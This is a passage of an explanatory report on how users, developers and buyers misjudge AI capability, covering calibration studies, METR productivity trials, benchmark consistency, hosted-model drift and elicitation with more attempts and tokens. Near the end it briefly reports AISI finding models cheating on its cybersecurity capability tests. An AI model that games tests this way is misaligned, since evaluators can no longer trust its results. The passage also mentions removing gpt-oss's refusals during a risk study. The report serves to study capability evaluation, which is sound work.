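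Downstream developers usually control the length and tone of what users see, so this effect matters to them. If a note-taking company changes its instructions to produce fuller notes, doctors may trust the notes more even though they are no more accurate. A developer could also use the effect to narrow both gaps. They narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability. However, the researchers filtered data they had already collected, so they simulated the remedy without testing it in a new trial.

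Better-calibrated confidence did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's probability. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. Participants agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. A doctor who knows the patient should be able to do more with a warning than a member of the public answering a physics question, but the experiment can't show how much more.

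### Programmers who believed they were faster

A user can judge every answer reasonably well and still be wrong about whether AI helps with the job. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this with programmers doing their normal work. They resemble downstream developers more closely than Prolific respondents do, because they were software professionals with a financial and personal interest in the result. However, they were using AI to write code and were not building products on top of a model.

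For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who maintained open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal odds. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool they liked or none at all. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

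Here is what people expected AI to do to the time per task, and what it did:

| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |

The programmers' time forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. But they were wrong about what AI would contribute, and months of using it barely changed their minds.

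One likely reason is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI. A programmer who finishes a repair in two hours with AI never finds out that the repair would have taken an hour and forty minutes without it. Working with AI also felt different. Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible.

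With only 16 participants, the slowdown is uncertain, and METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. It is more certain that the programmers misjudged the effect, because even at the low end of that range their belief afterwards would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

The programmers could also choose not to use AI. A programmer who wanted to finish quickly and judged the tools correctly would have left them off whenever they slowed the work down, and would have lost almost no time. Becker and colleagues therefore list excessive optimism among five likely causes of the slowdown. The others were the programmers' familiarity with their own code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about those projects, and its unreliability. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. But some said that working with AI took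 less effort, and a person might reasonably accept a slower method because it is less tiring.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this setting, which was unusually hard for AI. They say their results don't rule out large gains on small, new projects or in code the programmer doesn't know. A downstream developer building its first app on a rented model is often in one of those situations.

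### What holds for current tools

The 19% slowdown is now a historical result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones and covered more than 800 tasks. When they could use AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

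These figures probably understate the benefit of AI. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without it, and some refused to take part, though a pay cut to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. Becker and colleagues consider the data only very weak evidence about the size of the gain, but they think AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

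AI tools have kept improving. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026, randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had AI, the pilot compares the two models but doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with working without it.

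None of this shows whether people still overestimate the benefit, since a tool can be very useful and still be less useful than its users believe. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents gave lower median answers, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected the speed figure to be higher because AI makes it quick to do things that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a minor project.

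The survey recorded these beliefs but did not measure the actual gains. METR examined seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. During that same period, the programmers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. Both figures could be right, because the two groups did different work and value is different from speed. But the programmers in the trial also remembered working faster with AI, and their measured times contradicted this.

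People who judge their own speed correctly can still misjudge what their organisation gains. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million records of work events from 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and more autonomous agents raised coding productivity, but not all of the gain reached the firms' output. With agents, code took longer to review and more of the code needed revision. A manager who judged an agent by how fast it produces code would therefore expect too much from it.

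### Small tasks and the time AI takes

People make the same kind of mistake even on very simple tasks. In May 2026, a team based mainly at Stanford University published two studies of tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling error or writing a short thank-you message. Participants who used AI had a GPT-4o chatbot on the same page as the task.

The larger study, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), had 2,691 participants across three experiments. In one, people said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of the tasks, while other people who did the tasks used it for 47%. For the easiest tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. Almost nobody expected to need help adding two numbers or naming the colour that black and white make, but between 21% and 54% of people used the chatbot on a group of five such tasks.

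This gap is weaker evidence of misjudgement than it looks. The chatbot sat directly under the answer box, and a single message to it counted as use, even if the participant was only curious or wanted to check an answer. People may also accurately predict what they would prefer when opening a chatbot takes some effort. And when people predict how often they will use a tool, they are predicting their own behaviour, which they could get wrong while knowing exactly what the tool can do.

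The experiment on time is more informative. One group predicted how many seconds the tasks would take, and another group did them, either unaided or with AI.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Working unaided | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Working with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People accurately predicted how long tasks would take them without help, but thought tasks with AI would take half as long as they did. The time AI saved was too small to distinguish from zero, and on the easiest tasks using AI added ten seconds. Participants expected far less from another person's help than from AI, even when the researchers described that person as highly intelligent, so general optimism about help does not fully explain their overestimate of AI.

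The other study, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in 1,237 participants. They accurately predicted how long tasks would take without AI, but underestimated the time with AI by almost a minute. They expected AI to save them more than two minutes on one logic problem, but the problem took them nearly two minutes longer, partly because GPT-4o's answers were long and hard to follow. The same team ran both studies with similar tasks and the same model, so this one is a useful check on the result but not an independent replication.

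People seem to have considered the AI's work but overlooked their own. In the larger study, writing the request took 49 seconds on average, and waiting for and dealing with the reply took most of the remaining time. People probably didn't misjudge the model's ability, since GPT-4o can add two numbers and the researchers excluded wrong and low-quality answers from the comparison.

That distinction limits what the result means for a downstream developer. A note-taking company writes its instructions once, and its software sends them thousands of times, so the time spent typing them hardly matters. But the doctor still has to spend time reading each note. If the company counts the minutes the app saves in writing a note but not the minutes the doctor spends checking it, it will make the mistake that Yu and colleagues describe.

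The evidence is mixed on whether practice corrects this. In the larger study's third experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked unaided. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although it was. The researchers measured this effect within one sitting, so it may be short-lived. In the smaller study, how often people used AI in everyday life had no detectable relationship with how wrong they were.

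### Does anyone underestimate AI?

None of these experiments found that people underestimate AI on average, but they were poorly suited to finding it. Yu and colleagues chose tasks that take under five minutes, so AI could save little time and people could easily expect too much. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that the models often got wrong, and in METR's first trial programmers worked on code they knew extremely well. People might well underestimate AI in an experiment with work that takes a person a week and a current AI agent an afternoon. The models in these studies are also old. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are far behind the best models of late 2026, so someone who still judges AI by them could now be expecting too little.

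Some results hint at how underestimation could arise. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, BERT predicted that people would revise their expectations 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one, in line with a pattern in the survey data. If a model fails an easy question, people tend to assume it will fail harder ones too. That is sensible with a human candidate, but a model can fail easy questions and still answer harder ones, so a company that sees one silly mistake in a demonstration may reject a model that would have done the job. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that an app that hedges every answer could also lead its users to underestimate the model.

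METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in its survey. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR leans towards thinking this made their estimates more accurate, but says they may have overcorrected.

Qi and Wang cite a survey of ordinary employees that gives some further reason to suspect underestimation. In it, 62% called AI significantly overhyped, while 86% said they were not using AI tools to their full potential. But people leave tools unused for many reasons, including lack of time and company rules.

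The experiments also compare people's beliefs with what ordinary users achieved with AI, so they miss abilities that those users didn't elicit. The programmers in METR's first trial mostly used their tools in fairly basic ways, and Becker and colleagues say that better elicitation might have made the AI more reliable. They also had early evidence that autonomous agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for some of the same projects, though typically without all the required tests and documentation. The programmers may therefore have overestimated how much time AI was saving them while underestimating what the same model could do with a better set-up. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they think a model can do at its best, and then work hard to elicit its best performance.

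## Tests in which published scores overstate performance in use

A company choosing a model usually starts with scores that someone else measured. Such a score can be correct and still be well above the success rate the company's customers will see. The test may require one good answer where the product needs hundreds, or accept work that a professional would send back. The company may also receive a slightly different model from the one tested, combine it with other software, or sell the product to people unlike those in the test data. Researchers have measured most of these gaps directly.

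### One right answer and sixteen

Most benchmarks report how often a model gets a question right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models get easy questions right every time. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote 136 groups of four questions. The questions in each group test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a rearranged picture. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

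The researchers put each question to 18 models six times. From the six answers they calculated the chance that four tries at all four questions in a group would be right, which means 16 right answers out of 16. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four of the *c* right answers. This is a severe measure. One wrong answer in six lowers a question's score from 1 to 1/3, and a group's score is the product of the scores of its four questions. These are the results for six of the models:

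| Model | One try | Same question, four tries | Four versions, four tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by less than seven points in the first column and by 29 points in the last. The bottom two rows are smaller, faster models that a company might choose to save money, and they are far less consistent than their single-try scores suggest.

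GPT-6.2 Astra's score barely fell when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, because when it got a question wrong, it nearly always got it wrong on every try. Its score fell more when it had to answer four different wordings of the question correctly. A developer can learn most of how such a model handles a particular wording from one try, but a right answer doesn't guarantee that the model will get a reworded version right. GPT-6 Luna also gave different answers to the same question from one try to the next, so a single successful demonstration of that model is much weaker evidence that it will succeed again.

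The scores in the table come from models running at their highest tested settings for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. Higher effort is slower and more expensive, so developers often have a reason to turn it down. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score in the last column fell from 80.5% to 63.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 67.6% to 35.3%. A company that relies on the high-effort score but buys the model's service at low effort will overestimate its product.

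About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and extra effort did little to reduce those errors. People found the picture questions easiest and the logic and arithmetic questions hardest, while the order was reversed for the models. Vafa and colleagues studied people's habit of guessing from one answer to the next, which is especially misleading here because someone who watches a model solve a logic puzzle will naturally trust it to count the pills in a photograph.

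The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary requests. The results also don't show that people are more consistent than models. Four people, who were not asked to answer 16 times, each tried one question from every group without a calculator. They were right 91% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

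### What happens over fifty steps

Consistency matters more when a product uses an AI agent, because every extra step is another chance to fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *pⁿ*. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time at each step will complete 50 steps without an error about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 36%. To complete 95% of its 50-step tasks without an error, the agent would need to succeed 99.9% of the time at each step.

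The formula makes the strong assumption that errors are independent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try, so if its errors had fallen at random, it would have had about a 70% chance of answering a question correctly all 16 times. It scored 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. An agent can also notice a failed step and repeat it, which the formula leaves out. The 61% is therefore a poor forecast for any particular product, but it explains why a product can fail often even when its model's score looks nearly perfect.

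### Code that passes its tests

Benchmarks need an automatic way to score answers, and programming benchmarks usually do this by running tests on the code. In a real software project, a *maintainer* (someone who looks after the project) reads each proposed change, called a pull request or PR, and decides whether to merge it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects.

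METR hired four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

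After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without it. Even on the adjusted figures, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections concerned style, which a company building a quick prototype might not mind. Other rejected changes passed the tests but broke something else in the project or did not solve the problem.

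The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as inconsistent in judging good AI code as in judging good human code, which cannot be confirmed from these data. The reviews also differed from normal practice because the problems were old and the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used much larger tasks. The human solutions to its 18 tasks averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, plus or minus 19 points. When METR's staff read the code, they found that working code often lacked adequate tests or documentation, as in Becker and colleagues' early evidence on the same model. The percentages are rough because the comparison covered one model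 and few tasks, but the direction is the same as in the later study.

Test suites can also make a benchmark understate a model's performance. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that projects write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests can reject a different solution that also works. The effect was small in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests and would have accepted one on only 1 of 27 problems.

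METR does not treat its result as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR also expects better instructions to remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. Across all five models, acceptance rates rose about ten points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. When METR counted only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to four points, with a large margin of error.

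The note-taking company from the clinic example faces the same problem when it reads a medical exam score. It is easy to mark automatically whether a model picked the right diagnosis from a list, but the company needs to know whether a doctor would sign the note. Somebody has to read the notes to find that out.

### The same model from a different host

Even a test that measured the right thing would mislead a company that received a different model from the one tested. This can happen with *open-weight* models, whose makers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that training produces. Most customers pay a hosting company to run these models because the largest ones need expensive hardware. The host may *quantise* the model to save money, which means storing its weights with less precision, or it may set up the software incorrectly.

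*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that customers can use to check whether a hosted service is running an unaltered model. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then counts how often two answers have the same word fragment in the same position. If the models are the same, answers from different sources should match about as often as answers from the same source. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically caught an altered model 77% of the time.

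Gao and colleagues then tested services from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. At the 5% false-alarm rate the researchers used in their simulations, chance alone would flag one or two. Some services' answers differed more from the original model's than those of an entirely different model would have. Each check cost less than a dollar, so even a very small company could afford one.

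A hosted service that differs from its reference model is not necessarily less accurate. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, measured how far seven hosted services differed from a reference model and found little connection with their accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. Seven services are too few to rule out a connection, and tests with short answers may also miss damage. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* recommends a mathematics test with very long answers, on the grounds that shorter benchmarks hide the harm done by quantisation.

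Moonshot AI, which trains the open-weight Kimi models, has found that hosts of the same model differ widely in how well they handle tool calls, which agents depend on. A *tool call* is an instruction that a model writes in a strict format so that other software can carry it out, for example to look up a patient's medication list. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and counts how many of the resulting tool calls have a valid format. In November 2025, Moonshot's own service scored 100% with Kimi K2 0905. Five of twelve outside hosts also scored 100%, but four scored between 72% and 73%.

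A company that chose the model based on its official results and then bought from one of those four would have found more than a quarter of its tool calls unusable. Software can easily catch format errors, but it is harder to notice when a model calls a tool at the wrong time. Groq's tool calls were all valid, but its service fell well short of Moonshot's standard for calling tools in the same situations as the official service.

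The low scores probably come more from software problems than from deliberate cost-cutting. Moonshot ran the same checks on vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for running models, and they scored 76% and 73%. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that tool calls were broken when an engineer first tried to run the model on vLLM. Moonshot also traced many customers' complaints about low benchmark scores to wrong settings. Moonshot sells a hosting service that competes with the companies it ranks, but it has published half of its test requests and the software for running them, so any host can dispute a result.

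Unofficial resellers are a much worse risk. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to closed models, often in countries where the provider does not offer them. They found 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of three resellers. They also tried to identify the models behind 24 of the resellers' offerings from the style of their answers, and 11 failed the check. This method is probabilistic and cannot prove that a reseller swapped the model, but whatever the cause, a buyer who relied on the score from Google's service would have greatly overestimated the resellers' accuracy.

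### The same name, a few months later

A company that buys directly from the provider can still end up with a different model after an update. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In *version drift*, the model stays the same but the provider changes its safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or withdraws the model itself. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives an example of product drift in which the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" available without interruption for nineteen months while serving ten successive releases under it.

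DeepSeek listed those changes in its release notes, so an attentive customer could have tested again. This is harder when behaviour changes without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Models also vary from one answer to the next, so a changed answer is weak evidence of a changed model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou checked for this variation when they compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023. They put the same questions to the same version twice, and its answers differed only 3% to 7% of the time, while the differences between versions were large on several tasks.

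Providers could make such changes easy to follow, but mostly do not. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers' public documents and services. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, and seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic's reports named a fixed version that customers could call, and some of the results in those reports came from other internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the report.

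Customers therefore have to take the match on trust, although the nine may not have changed their models. Abraham and Bucknall argue that better practice is feasible, because the hosting company Replicate already labels each model with a code computed from its contents, which lets customers check whether the model has changed.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that downstream developers run a fixed set of tests on every update and adopt the update only if it passes. This works only while the provider still offers the old version. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service listed it until September, so how long a developer can keep using an old version may depend on where it buys access. An update can also improve a model, and a company that still relies on its old test results will then underestimate the model.

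### A chatbot whose parts all work

A downstream developer can receive exactly the model it expected and still build a product that performs worse than the model's score suggests, because the model is only one part of the product. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use *cascade* to describe how the effects of components build up as each passes its output to the next.

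Their example is a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database supplies the employee's recent messages, which are about deadlines and working late. Another firm's AI service reads all this and classifies it as a mental-health crisis. The chatbot's server receives a crisis plan and passes it to a language model, which writes a suitable therapeutic reply. A passing remark about stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report.

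Given a crisis plan, the language model wrote a good reply to someone in crisis, and it would have earned full marks on a benchmark of such replies. The database also returned the right messages. Even the classifier's score could be both accurate and impressive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it correctly classifies 95% of messages from people in crisis and 95% of all others, and that 20 of every 2,000 messages come from someone in crisis. It flags 19 of those 20, but also 99 of the other 1,980. About five in six alarms are therefore false, and each one triggers the rest of the system.

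Neumann and Singh use the chatbot as an illustration and report no measurements. The closest measured result comes from the system prompt experiment by Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, in which moving a fact from one layer of instructions to another changed the output. Hosts can also add components that a customer may overlook. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks, so two products built on the same GPT-5 model may refuse different requests.

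Testing the whole chatbot on realistic messages would reveal the false alarms without any theory of cascades. But Neumann and Singh point out that such a test often cannot show which combination of parts caused them. The company might then replace the language model when it should have changed what the database sends to the classifier.

### The Epic sepsis model

A score can also fail to carry over because people use a product in a different place from where its maker tested it. The best-known case, which predates today's language models, is a model that Epic, a large American maker of software for hospital records, supplied to hospitals to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing, on a scale that measures how often a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not.

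In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model scored 0.63. At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, it would have raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight alerts would have been for a patient with sepsis.

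Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. A hospital can change the alert level to trade missed cases against false alarms, but this cannot change the 0.63, which covers every possible alert level. Part of the gap may exist because Epic and the Michigan researchers used different definitions to identify sepsis cases, but that doesn't help a hospital whose doctors use the researchers' definition.

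Later work found that the score depended heavily on the hospital and on which predictions researchers counted. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in one American network and got scores from 0.55 to 0.73, with lower scores where sepsis was more common and patients had more other illnesses. Kamran and colleagues (2024), again at Michigan, obtained 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The higher figure included predictions made after doctors had begun to act, when the record already contained signs of their suspicions, so those predictions could be accurate without being useful. Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first, in effect accepting that a score from one hospital does not reliably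 predict performance at another.

These tests show how far a buyer would misjudge a model by taking its published score at face value, but not how many buyers do so. The Michigan researchers compared a vendor's figure with a measured one and did not ask any hospital what it had expected when it switched the model on. METR's test with maintainers and the audits of hosting companies have the same limit. A hospital that assumed the vendor's figure was inflated would have misjudged the model by less than the full gap, and one that never looked at the figure could have expected any level of performance.

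## Tests in which a model does more than was first measured

Published scores can also be too low. A score records what a model did with particular instructions, tools and computation, and the same model can often do more with a better set-up. A company that treats the score as the model's limit will underestimate the model. Drawing out this extra ability is called elicitation, and it can range from rewriting a few sentences of instructions to further training that costs millions of dollars.

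### Better instructions and more attempts

A developer can ask a model to work through a problem step by step, or show it a few solved examples first. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared such methods by their *compute-equivalent gain*. This gain is *C′*/*C* when a model trained with computation *C* does as well with the method as a model trained with a larger amount *C′* does without it. They estimated a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks for step-by-step instructions. For solved examples, the estimate was more than 26 on one language benchmark and less on others.

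Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and have little confidence in any single figure. The figures are also old, and newer models often reason step by step by default, so a developer probably gains less by asking them to. Instructions still help when they supply information the model couldn't otherwise have, such as what a clinic's abbreviations mean.

A developer can also let the model try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

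1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time. This inconsistency makes a product unreliable, and it also means that someone who tries the model only once may not see what it can do.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. On five benchmarks, letting each model submit up to 999 answers to a task raised success rates by 6 to 17 percentage points over the first answer alone. On two of the five, models made 90% of the gain within three submissions.

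These gains are larger than developers could expect in most products. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, and in half the runs they told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the gain was 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

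Extra attempts therefore help a product only if something can pick out the right answer. A programmer can test five versions of a bug fix to see which one works. The note-taking app can write five drafts of a clinic note, but somebody still has to know which draft has the right dose.

### More computation

Models read and write text in fragments called *tokens*, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on a task. McFadyen and colleagues raised these limits to between 5 and 30 million tokens. The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The first column compares results at the new limit with results at the highest limit that testers typically use.

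| Benchmark | Gain from a larger token limit | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains in the columns overlap and can't be added together, because a model with more tokens also has room for more submissions. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The HealthBench row mixes two scales. The first figure is in the benchmark's own points, while for the second the researchers counted any answer above the median score as a success.

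Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little with a larger token limit because testers already allow millions of tokens on them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, reports a much larger gain of about 25% on software tasks, but it starts from a limit of one million tokens. A company that tries a model with a small token limit may therefore miss much more of what the model can do than a professional tester does.

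AISI found some of the largest effects in cybersecurity, where it estimates the length of the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

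Such runs are not especially expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, the average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so each further gain required twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

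Irregular suggests choosing a limit by the *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $2 run succeeds 4% of the time, a $10 run 40% and a $40 run 50%. The costs per success are then $50, $25 and $80. A company that tried only the $2 runs would conclude that the model was incapable and expensive, even though $10 runs would halve the cost per success.

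Until late 2025, larger token limits rarely changed results because models got stuck early. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens, so a test procedure that suited 2024 models may understate what 2026 models can do. Most of the evidence comes from tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for all software tasks.

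A higher score does not always mean more ability. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cybersecurity capability tests. A tester who doesn't read the records of a long run could mistake a way around the task for a solution.

### Tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning

Tools can supply what a model lacks, such as current information or a way to run code, but how much they help depends on the task. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss model to use a web browser. In biology, most of the model's improvement came from browsing and from the removal of its refusals. In cybersecurity exercises, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

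Scaffolding has sometimes made a large difference. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, uses the software benchmark SWE-bench to compare the best model in a very simple scaffold with the best scaffold built by outside developers. In late 2024 the better scaffold raised the success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in a simple scaffold did worse than the previous generation's best agent, so a company could lose performance by switching to a newer model and discarding its old scaffold.

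The gap had narrowed by late 2025. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, whether the benchmark had become too easy, or whether developers needed more time to build scaffolds for the newest models. Changing the test set-up can also make little difference. When METR moved its tests to new software and added tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error.

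Forecasting is an example of what an outside company can add to a model. The company Cassi built a system that breaks a question about the future into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, this system and some others have probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate that such systems are about nine months ahead of the models alone. The estimate was already about nine months old, and several people in the field thought it was too low.

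Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it typically costs less than 1% of what the original training cost, which means many organisations that could never train a leading model can afford to fine-tune one. The gain can be large or almost zero, depending on what the model has already learned, and OpenAI saw both results when it fine-tuned gpt-oss.

### Why both ends of the value chain miss capability

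An upstream provider tests a model before most of its customers have built anything with it. The provider can test the model with the tools and scaffolds that exist at the time, but not with the medication database that a note-taking company will connect later. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer, in which the provider introduces protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability the provider considers dangerous.

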